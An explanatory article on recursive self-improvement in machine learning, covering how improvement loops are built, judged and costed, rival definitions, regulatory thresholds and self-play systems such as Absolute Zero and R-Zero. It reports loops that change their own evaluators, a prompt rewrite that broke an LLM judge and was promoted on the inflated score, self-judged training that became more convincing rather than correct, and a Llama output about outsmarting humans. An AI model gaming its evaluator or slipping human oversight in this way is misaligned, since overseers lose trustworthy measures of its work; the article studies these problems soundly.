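# Recursive self-improvement in machine learning: what counts as a closed loop, and how to measure closure and grounding

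## The parts of a self-improvement loop

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is a process in which an AI system helps to produce a better version of itself, which then helps to produce the next one. The statistician I. J. Good described the idea in 1965, when no machine could attempt it. Parts of it are now routine engineering. Language models write training examples for their successors, coding agents rewrite the software that runs them, and AI laboratories use their current models to build the next ones. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveys 1,250 papers from 2024 to 2026. Of these, 74 per cent date from 2026, though the sample is tilted towards recent work.

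These systems differ widely in what they change and what they cost, but they share a cycle, the improvement loop. A change is proposed and tested, the system keeps or drops it, and the next attempt starts from the result.

### One turn, step by step

One invented example is an agent that fixes bugs in other people's programs. Like any AI agent, it consists of a language model and a scaffold (called a "harness" in many papers), which is the surrounding software that supplies instructions, tools and memory and controls the order of work. Somebody has collected 100 bugs, each with a test that passes only when the bug is gone. The agent fixes 60 of them, and it is allowed to edit its own scaffold.

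A turn begins with a proposal. The agent reads the records of its 40 failures, finds that in many of them it submitted a fix without ever running the program, and edits its scaffold to require a run first. In the trial, a copy of the agent with the edited scaffold attempts all 100 bugs. Judging consists of running the tests, which show that it fixed 66. Selection follows a rule that somebody wrote beforehand, here "keep the edit if it beats the current score", so the edit stays. Finally, the loop carries the result forward, and the agent that writes the next edit runs on the new scaffold.

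Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas*, compress the turn into one line:

Aₜ₊₁ = R(Aₜ, F(P(Aₜ)))

Here Aₜ is the system at round t, P produces a candidate, F returns the candidate with feedback on it (the trial and the judging), and R determines which system goes into the next round (the carrying forward). Whether the loop counts as "recursive" depends most on the carrying forward. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) defines recursion by whether a retained change alters how the next improvement is made. For example, a change that forces a test run may well also make the agent better at checking its own edits, while a hint about one common type of bug would raise the score without making the agent better at editing itself.

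The judging step can accept edits that don't improve the agent. A language model's output usually varies between runs, so the same scaffold might fix 58 bugs in one run and 62 in the next. In *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) calculated how many edits a loop would accept if none of them made any difference. Suppose the loop scores the original agent and then 99 such edits, and accepts any edit that beats the best score so far. The nth score is the highest so far with probability 1/n, so the expected number of accepted edits is 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/100, or about 4.2. If chance alone moves the score with a standard deviation of two bugs, the best recorded score rises by about five bugs on average, even though the agent is no better than before. The calculation assumes that the errors are independent, which they usually aren't when every version faces the same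 bugs, so it is a reference point rather than a forecast.

The remedy is to audit the loop with a second set of bugs that it never uses for selection. Among 90 studies that describe their own systems as RSI, Chen, Zhu and Zheng found that 60 per cent tested the final system on tasks that had played no part in selection, and 22 per cent ran the whole loop at least twice and audited the outcomes. An AI assistant did much of the work of classifying the papers. In a random sample that human readers checked, the figures were 45 and 14 per cent.

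### What a loop can change

The bug-fixing agent changes only its scaffold. Such an edit takes effect at once and needs no training, and anyone can read it line by line and undo it. But additions to a scaffold take up room in the model's input every time the model runs, as *MetaRSI / RSI2* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) points out.

A loop can instead change the weights, the numbers inside the model that only training alters. What the model learns this way survives a change of scaffold and takes no extra compute when the model is used. But the model has to be trained, which risks damaging abilities it already had.

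Infrastructure means the chips, low-level programs and scheduling systems that engineers use to train and run models. AlphaEvolve, a coding agent from Google DeepMind, has found faster routines for multiplying matrices and better ways to schedule work in data centres. Gains like these make later training runs cheaper or quicker without making the models more capable. They benefit every model that uses the improved part, for as long as it stays in service.

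Changing the evaluator, which decides whether one version is better than another, needs more care. If the agent is allowed to replace some of the 100 bugs, a later score of 70 is no longer comparable with the earlier 60, because the new bugs may simply be easier. Chen, Zhu and Zheng found that the system changed its own evaluator, scoring guide or tests in 14 of their 90 studies, and 8 of those 14 reported no fixed outside reference to govern the changes. Chen, Wang and Qu mainly distinguish bounded improvement, which is judged by a fixed external evaluator, from open-ended improvement, in which the system may also rewrite the criteria or the process that improves it.

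That machinery includes the research process, which covers deciding which failures to study, which experiments to run and what to write down afterwards. Changes to this process are easily lost. Chen, Wang and Qu describe training pipelines with "scientific amnesia", in which a model keeps the behaviour it acquired in each training campaign but no knowledge accumulates about how to run the next one.

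Some improvements do not persist. An agent that rereads and corrects a draft fix improves one answer, but when the task ends, nothing remains for the next turn of the loop to build on. Weight updates that last for a single session are an in-between case.

### Three meanings of "closed"

People who write about RSI often speak of "closing the loop", and they mean at least three different things by it.

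The most common meaning of "closed" concerns how little people are involved in the loop. Chen, Wang and Qu distinguish three degrees of loop closure: a person reviews each change, an automatic signal picks the changes while people audit the outcomes and control deployment, or there is no human review. By their count, nearly all published work belongs to the middle group.

"Closed" can also describe where a loop's evidence comes from. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim, 2026) treats a loop as epistemically closed to the extent that its training targets, evidence and evaluator all come from the same family of models, with no independent check on correctness. A loop can run without people and still have such a check. When a chess program plays against itself overnight, nobody watches and the program generates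 every game, but the rules of chess decide who won, and the program cannot change them. A loop can also be epistemically closed with a person in it. If a model writes its own exercises, answers them and marks the answers, an engineer who approves each new version by reading the average mark adds no outside evidence, because the engineer sees only the marks the model gave its own answers.

Gains also have to reach the next model. An AI system may suggest a faster training method that nobody has time to test, or one that works in a small trial but is never used in the next model. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) defines operational closure (χ) as the fraction of a possible gain in research productivity that survives the development process and reaches the successor. χ can be high with many people involved, provided they check and merge the AI's contributions efficiently,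 and it can be low in a highly autonomous workflow whose output fails its evaluations. The time a gain takes to return is a separate quantity, so a loop with χ near 1 may still be slow.

A robotics experiment shows why these meanings need to be kept separate. In *What Stops Recursive Self-Improvement in Robotics?*, Wang (2026) let coding agents improve the software of a simulated household robot for 123 rounds. No person wrote any robot code, and every change had to pass physical tests in simulation, so the loop ran largely on its own and was open to evidence. Yet the robot never completed its task, which was to put mustard and mayonnaise on the top shelf of a fridge. Accepted changes were concentrated in the first step, perception, and the robot's programs never called the new models that the agents had installed to find the right shelf. Burtsev's χ refers to research productivity, so the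 parallel is loose, but the problem is the same in that improvements that passed their tests did not add up to a better robot. The loop was also not fully closed to people, who had to repair the testing software about twice for every skill change that the agents got accepted.

### Grounding and the ranking of evaluators

Grounding is correction from information or constraints that the model did not itself generate. It can come from sources other than people, and Zenil and colleagues list sensor readings, failed experiments and proof checkers among them. They also note that a large body of real data may correct the model very little if the model already represents what is in the data.

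Sources of grounding differ in how easily a loop can get wrong results past them. Chen, Wang and Qu rank formal verifiers highest, such as programs that check a mathematical proof line by line. A sound checker never accepts an invalid proof, however many attempts the loop makes. But it checks the statement as written, which may differ from the one the writer intended.

The next category is the results of running code, such as test results, compiler output and measured speed. The 100 bugs are an example. These results are reliable but incomplete, since a fix can pass its test and break something the test does not cover. The scoring program can also be wrong in unforeseen ways. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a loop in which one model rewrote the instructions for a second model, which judged code on a scale from 1 to 5. One rewrite replaced the entire scoring guide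 with a placeholder. The judge then returned prose without any ratings, and the scoring program silently recorded a 3 for every item. Because 3 happened to be closer to the human average than the judge's real ratings had been, the measured error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the loop promoted the rewritten instructions.

Learned judges, meaning models that grade the output of other models, rank below this. They can tell a plausible answer from an implausible one, but a loop trained on their verdicts will learn to produce plausible answers that are wrong. In Zhou (2026), *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, a small language model answered school mathematics problems, judged its own answers without seeing the solutions, and trained towards the ones it had approved. The judge's pass rate rose from 0.72 to 0.94, while true accuracy stayed at about 0.20. Under the same conditions, rewarding a match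 with the known answer instead raised accuracy a little and did not inflate the judge's pass rate any further. Zhou had deliberately kept accuracy low by suppressing the model's written reasoning. With reasoning allowed, the gap between the judge's pass rate and true accuracy shrank to roughly a tenth. The danger is greatest on tasks the model often gets wrong, which are also the tasks where improvement is most wanted.

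The model's own confidence ranks lowest. It takes almost no effort to obtain, but a training reward based on it favours the mistakes the model is most certain of. Chen, Wang and Qu cite an experiment in which models criticised their own text for ten rounds with no outside check. The amount of new information per round fell by 55 per cent, and a single verification step in the third round restarted progress.

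The same survey observes, without measuring it, that the most convincing cases of self-improvement cluster near the top of this ranking. Consistent with this, Tan and colleagues found that 69 per cent of 45 recent systems improved against a target that a machine can check, such as a test suite or an answer key. Most of what we know about these loops therefore comes from subjects where checking is easy, and it may not apply to others.

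### What one step costs

Resource use per step is everything that goes into one accepted improvement: computation, human hours, outside evaluations (the test runs, measurements or expert ratings that the loop has to obtain from beyond the model) and calendar time. It includes rejected attempts, which can account for most of the total. *UniEvo-VL* (2026), a method by which a model for images and text learns from its own corrected pictures, accepted 1,202 of 4,188 attempts, and gathering them took 154 of the run's 163 GPU-hours (hours of work by one graphics chip).

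Proposing a change usually costs less than testing it. *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* (2026) reports that, for a coding agent that edits itself, proposing a change costs 12 cents, while testing it on 50 programming tasks costs $6 and takes 2.6 processor-hours. At those rates, testing one edit on the bug-fixing agent's 100 bugs costs about $12. If the agent tries twenty edits and keeps two, each kept edit has cost about $120, and if one of those only appeared to help by chance, the one real improvement cost $240. The gap is smaller in *Hyperagents* (2026), another system of self-modifying agents, where a hundred rounds used about 33 million tokens (fragments of text) for modifications and about 50 million for evaluation.

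Letting a learned judge compare the versions first saves money. In the tree-search system, a judge call costs 4.4 cents and a new version needs at most ten calls, so the comparison costs at most 44 cents instead of $6. But the judge is a weaker evaluator, and many loops face some form of this tradeoff.

A loop's financial cost does not reflect all the resources it uses. Wang's robot loop took one to three hours a round and several weeks in all, not counting the human repairs. For this reason, *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, recommends that papers report computation, tool use, time and human input together. Few papers report enough to show that the loop was worth the resources it used. Only 37 per cent of the studies that Chen, Zhu and Zheng examined compared the loop with another method on an equal budget. In the others, a plain search with the original system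 might have done as well with the same resources.

### Five questions for any loop

Five questions are enough to compare loops as different as a chess program and a laboratory. The answers for the invented agent are short.

| Question | The bug-fixing agent |
|---|---|
| What changes? | The scaffold |
| What stays fixed? | The model's weights, the 100 bugs and the rule for keeping an edit |
| Who or what decides that a change is better? | The tests, by counting fixed bugs |
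| What comes from outside? | The bugs and tests, which people wrote, and the results of running each fix |
| What does a step cost? | About $120 and 54 processor-hours per kept edit, plus whatever time people spend mending the tests |

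## Rival definitions of recursive self-improvement

Those answers would let an engineer rebuild the bug-fixing agent, but they don't establish whether it is an example of RSI. An AI wrote an edit that improved an AI, and the improved version will write the next edit. Some writers would call that RSI, while others would first want to know whether the new version writes better edits than the old one did. Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, requires only that an AI system design and create a better one, which then does the same. Scribner (2026), in *The AI doomsday fear hidden in self-improving AI*, adds that the model must do this without human guidance. That condition would exclude nearly all published work called RSI, since people still audit the outcomes.

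### Good, seed AI and the Gödel machine

Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, he argued that "an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines" and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow (quoted in Salvaggio, 2026, *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*). Good's starting condition is strict, since the loop begins only when a machine has surpassed every human, but he did not specify how much better each later machine must be or how much harder it would be to design. If each generation gained half as much as the one before, machines would go on designing better machines forever, but their total gain would never reach twice the first generation's gain.

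In the account of "seed AI" that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, set out from 2001 onwards, self-improvement has to expand the system's capacity to improve, and a higher score on its tasks is not enough. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) connects this requirement with a classification by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. At his lowest level, a program changes its own code without necessarily gaining anything, as some computer viruses do. "Weak" RSI improves performance within a fixed method and has diminishing returns, while "strong" RSI improves the ability to improve. The paper places virtually all of today's language-model systems in the weak group. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI: A Survey* (Wu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) rates current systems slightly higher. It finds that systems have, in limited settings, improved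 the way they produce later updates, though no study has established reliable acceleration.

The strictest definition comes from the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, who described the Gödel machine in 2003. One part of the machine acts in the world and collects reward, while another searches for proofs. The search derives theorems from axioms that describe the hardware, the environment, the reward and the machine's initial program. Its goal is to prove that switching to a particular new program now would bring more expected reward than keeping the old code and continuing to search. When it finds such a proof, the machine switches. The new program may replace any part of the old one, including the proof search.

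A machine that proved only that a rewrite helps might lock itself into a small gain and miss a large one. Schmidhuber's theorem accounts for the value of continuing to search before rewriting, so one proof covers both the rewrite and its effects on all later rewrites.

A Gödel machine is grounded in its axioms and the rules of logic, which put it at the top of the ranking of evaluators. But if the axioms misdescribe a chip or the environment, the machine can validly prove that a harmful rewrite is beneficial. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) points out that the machine also needs complete knowledge of itself, and that Gödel's incompleteness theorems limit what it can prove. Some good rewrites may therefore have no proof.

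Even where a proof exists, finding it can take far more effort than the rewrite is worth. Suppose that each line of a proof could continue in ten ways and that the shortest proof has 20 lines. A computer that checked a billion candidates a second would need about 3,200 years to check all 10²⁰ candidates of that length. A better search would take less time, but a realistic proof would also be much longer. To prove that the bug-fixing agent should run programs before submitting a fix, someone would need a formal account of a language model with billions of weights and of bugs that nobody has seen yet. Testing the edit on 100 known bugs, by contrast, costs about $12. This difference probably helps explain why, as Zhang and colleagues report, the builders of working systems have replaced the proofs with statistical estimates and benchmark scores.

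### Where current definitions draw the line

Genewein and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, use the broadest current definition. Their report on how AI might develop beyond human level defines RSI as the process in which AI facilitates its own research and development, and the resulting AI facilitates it further. No program has to rewrite itself, and people may take part. Improvements can pass from one generation to the next through better code and designs, which the researchers compare to genes, or through reusable products of earlier work, such as software tools, proofs and written reasoning, which they compare to culture. AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself, improved in the second way while its design stayed the same. Agents can also divide up their work and reinvest the resources this frees, but Genewein and colleagues are unsure how much that matters at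 present, because most agents in today's groups are generalists with different instructions.

On this view, RSI is a matter of degree, and weak forms of it are already in use. Chen, Wang and Qu distinguish more sharply between bounded and open-ended improvement. A bounded loop converges. On a fixed set of 100 bugs, for example, the best possible score is 100, so anyone can check how close a system has come. An open-ended loop may rewrite its own criteria or machinery, so it has no such fixed reference point for measuring progress.

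Plenty of current work fits neither description. The bug-fixing agent edits the scaffold it uses to write edits, which is part of its improvement machinery, but the 100 bugs remain a fixed anchor. Elsewhere in their survey, Chen, Wang and Qu define open-ended RSI differently, as closed loops that also modify their own evaluators, which would make the agent clearly bounded. They also acknowledge that their scheme takes the objective as given, so a loop that efficiently pursues an outdated goal looks the same as one that pursues a good goal.

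Li, Li and Li (2026), in *From 0-to-1 to 1-to-N*, wanted something they could check against published systems. They use the working term "MetaAI" for systems that people start and AI then extends, and they set four criteria for what they call recursive self-design:

1. There is a target system whose code, tools, prompts or workflow can be inspected and modified.
2. An AI-driven process proposes the changes, as opposed to chance or a human author.
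3. Results on an external task influence which versions survive.
4. Surviving versions can be the starting point for later rounds.

Li and colleagues contrast this with ordinary optimisation, which they write as

Dₜ₊₁ = Dₜ, xₜ₊₁ = Ω(xₜ; Dₜ)

Here D is the space of possible designs, x is the current choice within it, and Ω is the search procedure. The choice moves while the space stays the same. In recursive self-design the system that does the searching changes as well:

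Sₜ₊₁ = Ψ(Sₜ, Rₜ, Cₜ)

S is the agent's current design, R is the feedback on its performance, C is the set of constraints that people impose, and Ψ is the process that produces the next design. A change in the number of retries would be weak evidence of recursive self-improvement, and a new way of editing files would be stronger evidence. By these criteria, the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that rewrites its own code, qualifies in full. ShinkaEvolve, in which language models mutate programs written to solve a given problem, falls short because its own improvement engine is not the main thing that evolves.

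An advantage of the four criteria is that a reader can apply them to a system's description without running the system. But they concern only the loop's form, so an agent that keeps worthless edits because its test scores are noisy would satisfy all four.

### Recursive gain

Sunehag (2026), in *From Grind to Grasp*, defines RSI by what the next improvement costs. Let rₜ be the system at generation t. Its task is to produce a successor better than itself, and a fixed evaluator looks at producer and successor together and assigns the step a gain level q. Write w(r, q, λ) for the least work with which system r can achieve a step of level q, if it receives at most λ symbols of task information from outside. The round that leads from rₜ to rₜ₊₁ shows positive recursive gain when rₜ helped to produce rₜ₊₁ and, for some common q and λ,

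w(rₜ₊₁, q, λ) < w(rₜ, q, λ)

with both values finite. The successor can also qualify by reaching a higher gain level than its producer can, with the same information and the same work budget. Recursive self-improvement, for Sunehag, is a chain r₀ → r₁ → … → r_K in which every round shows positive recursive gain under one evaluator, one system boundary and one rule for counting work.

To test whether rₜ "helped," an experimenter replaces a component of rₜ and checks whether the production of the successor changes. A component that the system only copies into its successor does not count.

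Suppose a system scores 60 and needs 100 units of work to produce a successor that scores 65. If the successor can gain another five points for 80 units, the recursive gain is positive. If it needs 130 units, there is no recursive gain for a five-point step, even though the scores are still 60, 65 and 70. If the work per round kept changing by the same ratio in each case, both systems would climb from 60 to 90 in six rounds, but the total work would be about 369 units in the first case and about 1,276 in the second.

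The evaluator has to measure each gain relative to the system that produced it. With a fixed target of 70, the successor would look more efficient merely because it starts at 65 and has half as far to go. The evaluator's designers also have to judge whether five points at 85 are comparable with five points at 60, and a different judgement could reverse the result.

The work needed for each improvement can't keep falling forever. If work comes in whole units and every successful attempt takes at least one, a system that starts at 100 units can reduce that number at most 99 times for the same gain level and the same information. After that, it has to aim for larger improvements or use different information.

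Progress can speed up without any recursive gain. If the successor has twice the computing power, say 20 units a day instead of 10, the 130-unit step takes 6.5 days, whereas the 100-unit step took 10. Sunehag gives a related reason for counting human and machine work separately. The 100 units might be 40 hours of researchers' time and 60 hours of machine time, while the 130 units might be 20 hours of researchers' time and 110 hours of machine time. Total work has risen, but if researchers' time was the bottleneck, the improvement arrives sooner. A laboratory could truthfully report that AI has accelerated its research even if each improvement takes more work than the last.

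A successor may be a better improver than its producer and still show no recursive gain, because the remaining problems are harder. Suppose the old improver would need 160 units to improve the new system, and the new improver needs 130. The new improver is more skilled, but the difficulty of the job has increased by more than its skill has. Chen, Zhu and Zheng recommend a swap test, in which an earlier and a later improver work on the same starting system with the same budget. This test isolates the improver's skill, while Sunehag's criterion also depends on how hard the remaining problems are. Yudkowsky's "capacity to improve" could refer to either measure.

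Few researchers have run such a test. Of the 26 studies in Chen, Zhu and Zheng's sample that claim a better improver, 23 report some related comparison, but only 4 start an earlier and a later improver from the same material on a matched budget. A direct comparison for AIDE², a research agent that rewrites a research agent, was inconclusive. Results can also depend on the underlying model. In STOP, a system that improves its own improvement program, the improved version helped with GPT-4 but not with GPT-3.5 or Mixtral.

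Burtsev uses "recursive gain" in a second technical sense, to mean how strongly greater AI capability raises research productivity. Recursive gain in this sense can therefore be positive even while each further improvement becomes harder.

### Scales of self-improvement

Several groups define recursive self-improvement by levels rather than as a yes-or-no question, and their levels measure different things. According to *Compile Once, Run Cheap* (2026), a study of robot skills, Duan and colleagues use five levels, which run from executing improvements to improving the improvement process itself. Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?* describes what appears to be the same scale, with humans still handling most of the development at the lower levels. Such a scale ranks systems by how much of the work of improvement they have taken over. *Compile Once, Run Cheap* places its own loop at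 the first three levels and does not claim the fifth.

*Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) instead ranks evidence in four levels, for systems that act in the physical world. At L0, a system adapts within one task but the benefit doesn't last beyond it. L1 requires a retained gain that helps in later, independent attempts. At L2, the system has revised part of its own improvement process, and the revision governs later updates. L3 requires a controlled comparison in which the revised improver does better than the old one. Human involvement and the evaluator's independence don't affect the level, so a fully autonomous system could remain at L0 while a supervised one reaches L3. By analogy, the bug-fixing agent would reach L2 if its gain held up in new attempts, since it writes its next edit on the revised scaffold. To reach L3, the revised scaffold would have to do better than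 the old one in a swap test.

*Who Improves the Robot?* (2026) defines six levels, L0 to L5, by what the system changes and how far the benefit extends. The extent of the benefit matters because a robot that gets better at opening one door may have changed the same file as one that gets better at learning to open doors. Reviewing past work for the paper required checking how each experiment defined a task, and several protocols did not establish any improvement beyond the task the system had practised.

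A "level 3" in one paper therefore has no counterpart in another. Duan and colleagues' scale could help describe how a laboratory divides work between people and machines. The evidence scale is more useful for judging whether a published claim of RSI is justified, because a system cannot move up it just by being given more permissions.

### Three borderline cases

The definitions agree about a machine that redesigns itself ever more efficiently but differ on more ordinary technology. The table below applies each definition to three familiar loops. The seed AI column covers any gain in the capacity to improve.

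| Case | Structural view (Genewein and colleagues) | Four criteria (Li and colleagues) | Seed AI | Recursive gain (Sunehag) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic tuning of a model's settings | Yes, weakly | No | No | No, unless the tuned model helps with the next tuning |
| A compiler that compiles itself | Same structure, but no AI | No | No | Perhaps once |
| Monthly retraining on user data | Yes, if the model's output helps its successor | Usually no | No, if the procedure stays the same | Unknown until measured |

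Automatic tuning tries out settings such as the learning rate, which controls how strongly a model changes in response to each example. Genewein and colleagues list automatic tuning among the weak loops that already exist. Li and colleagues exclude it because it runs a fixed search over a space that people defined. The exclusion seems right for the usual case, in which the tuned model does something unrelated, such as recognising photographs. Repeated tuning may improve such models, but none of them helps to tune the next.

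Whether a compiler satisfies Sunehag's inequality can depend on where the system boundary is drawn. A compiler translates the code that programmers write into instructions that a chip can execute, and many compilers are written in the language they translate. Suppose programmers add a technique to such a compiler's source code that makes translated programs faster. The old compiler translates the new source code into a compiler that applies the technique but does not yet benefit from it. When this compiler translates its own source code, it produces a faster compiler. This second pass is literally a program improving itself, but a third pass normally changes nothing, because the programmers supplied the idea. If the boundary includes only the compiler, and new source code counts as information from outside, the faster compiler can compile the next version with less work, which arguably satisfies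 the inequality for one round. If the boundary also includes the programmers, the saving is tiny compared with the work of inventing the next technique.

Retraining on user data is the hardest of the three. Every month, a company collects its chatbot's conversations, keeps the answers that users liked, and trains the next version on them. The model contributed to its successor by producing part of the data, and the users provide grounding. But Wu and colleagues caution that repeated optimisation alone does not establish recursive improvement, and the training procedure may stay the same all year. To find recursive gain, the company would have to check whether later versions need less data and computation for a comparable gain. A better chatbot may attract more users, who supply more data, so the product could improve faster without any gain in efficiency.

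### Who or what is the "self"?

Salvaggio, writing in November 2026, asks what the "self" in recursive self-improvement is. An improvement loop depends on an automatic signal that stands in for human judgement on a particular task. Something has to generate that signal, and something has to be able to change it. Salvaggio argues that a model cannot at present generate equally good signals for every layer of its own construction. He cites an experiment in which AI agents had to answer the research questions of unpublished papers on their own. The agents could build the experimental machinery, but they did not recognise when an approach had failed and they should start again. This is evidence about the agents of mid-2026, and later ones may do better, though the question about the "self" would remain.

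One could say that a whole company or supply chain improves from year to year, not just the model, and that calling this the model's "self"-improvement hides most of the people who do the work. A new language model depends on chipmakers, researchers who choose the experiments, firms that license records of office work, experts who write training exercises, and programmers who publish their code.

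Genewein and colleagues reply in a footnote that they mean "self" in the purely structural sense that the process refers back to itself, and that "recursive auto-improvement" would work just as well. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) takes the same position at more length. AI agents, people, automatic evaluators and computers can together form the system that improves, provided that the improvements from one cycle add to the capacity for the next. More participation by AI does not by itself show that this condition is met.

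The reply resolves the worry that RSI requires a machine with a self in some richer sense, but it also makes the concept very broad. On a purely structural reading, the chip industry has been recursively improving itself for decades, because engineers use computers to design better computers. A specific claim about AI therefore also has to state how much the AI contributed, which Sunehag's replacement test can show. The test keeps the company and its suppliers as they are, replaces the current model with last year's, and measures how much longer the next improvement takes. If it takes hardly any longer, the objection is correct for that company, but if work nearly stops, the model matters a great deal, even though hundreds of people work around it.

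### When a rule depends on the definition

These differences matter in practice when someone proposes to restrict RSI. Mark Brakel, policy director of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, did so in September 2026 in *We must pressure AI companies to immediately limit the use of recursive self improvement* (Brakel, 2026). He was responding to a joint statement by heads of state on the control of advanced AI. A company that wanted to comply with his proposal would have to know which of its activities count as RSI.

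The Institute for Security and Technology, an American non-profit, has begun work on thresholds for this purpose. In *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, Jackson considers how to tell routine AI development from true RSI, and which configurations call for stronger safeguards. Focusing on configurations is useful because a regulator can inspect how a company has set up a loop before it runs, whereas many of the properties in the definitions above become visible only afterwards.

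This drawback is especially severe for recursive gain. To measure it, someone must build the successor and let it attempt the next improvement, and by then the event the rule was meant to control has already happened. The measurement could still be used to halt the following round. The structural definition is too broad a basis for a rule, because limiting everything it covers would restrict every team that tunes its settings automatically. The four criteria of Li and colleagues are easy to check, but the bug-fixing agent meets them all, and its trials cost only $12, so requiring a license for it would be odd.

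A rule based on the popular phrase "without human guidance" would be easy to evade. A company could have an employee rubber-stamp each new version so that the loop no longer counts as unguided. To prevent this, the rule would have to specify what the reviewer sees and whether the reviewer has the time and authority to refuse. It would also have to define what counts as part of the system. Otherwise a developer could use one firm's model to propose changes and another's to test them, then argue that neither firm runs a loop.

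A usable threshold would probably combine facts that an outsider can check, such as whether a loop can alter its own evaluator or the weights of a widely used model, and how much computation it controls. Loops in which humans review each change could then face less stringent safeguards. But a laboratory with thousands of careful reviewers may turn its models' suggestions into better models faster than an unattended loop does, and a rule against autonomy would do little to slow it. Legislators who worry about the pace of progress would therefore also need to measure research output. The point at which feedback begins to sustain its own growth is a separate threshold.

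The Institute for Security and Technology's *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative* reports broad agreement that systems capable of RSI need a new kind of oversight, but no consensus yet on its form. Conitzer analyses the decision to start RSI as a game in which two parties each choose whether to start. An agreement not to start would require an event that both could recognise as the start, and there may be no such event if RSI is defined as a matter of degree.

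## Models trained on problems they set themselves

Researchers already run loops in which a model writes its own training problems and then updates its weights on the results. These loops change the model itself, whereas the bug-fixing agent edited only its scaffold. So far their gains have usually run out early, although they might seem natural candidates for such a starting event.

In self-play, a system generates its own tasks or opponents and trains on the outcomes. The method has long been used in board games, where the rules determine who won. A mathematics problem that a language model has just invented has no such rules, so the designers have to choose what counts as a right answer. One system from 2025 runs a program to obtain the answer, and another from the same year accepts whatever answer the model gives most often.

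### Absolute Zero: a program interpreter checks the answers

*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses one language model as both proposer and solver. The proposer writes short Python programs, each with an input, and a Python interpreter runs each program to get the output. Each task is a triple of program, input and output, with one part hidden from the solver. In deduction tasks, the solver predicts the output. In abduction tasks, it looks for an input that produces a given output, and any input that works counts as correct. In induction tasks, it sees some input-output pairs and a short description, and must write a program that also works on pairs it has not seen.

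At each training step, the proposer receives a few earlier tasks and an instruction to write something different. The system throws out programs that crash, use risky software packages or give different outputs on two runs. It adds the rest to a store of tasks, which began with a single program that returns its input. The solver then attempts a batch of tasks, the interpreter checks its answers, and reinforcement learning adjusts the weights to make well-rewarded outputs more likely. The proposer and solver share weights, so each update changes both.

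The rewards depend on s, the fraction of the solver's attempts at a task that succeed:

r_propose = 1 − s if 0 < s < 1, and 0 otherwise

r_solve = 1 for a correct answer, and 0 for a wrong one

A format rule then lowers the reward for a wrong answer to −0.5, and for a badly formatted one to −1.

The proposer receives a reward of 0.875 if the solver succeeds in one of eight attempts, and 0.125 if it succeeds in seven. It gets nothing for a task the solver never gets right, so it can't collect reward by writing impossible tasks. But the reward is highest for tasks that are nearly impossible, so a proposer that makes a task slightly too hard gets no reward instead of the highest one.

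The average of coding and mathematics scores for Qwen2.5-7B-Coder, a programming model with 7 billion weights, rose from 40.2 to 50.4. A model from the same family that had trained on 57,000 curated problems reached 48.6. Most of the improvement was in mathematics, which rose from 23.9 to 39.1 although the loop contained only programming tasks. Larger models gained more, with increases of 5.7 points at 3 billion weights and 13.2 at 14 billion. Llama 3.1 8B, from a different family, gained 3.2 points, less than the 4.5 it gained from curated problems.

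One control experiment helps show how recursive the loop is. On the plain version of the 7-billion-weight model, the full method raised the average from 39.8 to 46.8. When Zhao and colleagues rewarded the model for solving tasks but not for setting them, it still reached 45.4, so training it to set better problems added 1.4 of the 7 points. Task variety mattered more, since a run with deduction tasks alone reached only 43.3.

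"Zero" in the name refers to this stage of training. The base models had already learned from enormous amounts of human text and code, which is why they could write programs. The interpreter checks only the answers, not the reasoning behind them. One Llama run produced a passage about a plan to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". A few odd passages are weak evidence about what a model would do, but nothing in the loop would have discouraged them. Zhao and colleagues conclude that such systems still need human oversight.

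### R-Zero: the majority answer counts as correct

An interpreter can't help with a problem that nobody can turn into a program. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025) designed the loop in *R-Zero* to work without one, and tried it mainly on mathematics. They made two copies of a base model, a Challenger that writes problems and a Solver that answers them. The Solver answers each problem ten times, and its most frequent answer becomes the label, which the loop treats as correct.

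The Challenger's reward depends on p, the fraction of the ten answers that match the label:

r = 1 − 2 |p − ½|

A problem on which five of ten answers agree earns the full reward of 1, while one on which nine agree earns 0.2. The system then subtracts a repetition penalty equal to the share of the batch made up of problems worded like that one. If a quarter of the problems are near copies of one another, each of them loses 0.25, though no reward falls below zero. Removing this penalty lowered the final mathematics average by 3.3 points.

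One round has three stages:

1. The Challenger trains for five steps while the Solver stays fixed.
2. The Challenger writes 8,000 problems, the Solver answers each ten times, and the system keeps those on which between three and seven answers match the label.
3. The Solver trains for 15 steps on the problems that remain, with a reward of 1 for an answer that matches the label and 0 for any other.

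The next round starts from the new pair of models. Labelling alone takes 80,000 answers a round.

The Challenger's reward is highest for problems on which half of the Solver's answers contradict the label. Such problems are good to learn from if the correct answer is known, but the weakness of this design is that the label comes from a vote among those same answers. A label with only three votes out of ten can still enter the training set.

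Huang and colleagues measured how often the labels were right by having stronger models solve the problems. The results for the Qwen3 model with 4 billion weights are as follows.

| Round | Mathematics average | Correct labels according to GPT-4o | Correct labels according to Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 42.58 | | |
| 1 | 48.06 | 79% | 71.0% |
| 2 | 48.44 | 69% | 56.2% |
| 3 | 49.07 | 63% | 48.8% |
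| 4 | 46.52 | not measured | 42.2% |

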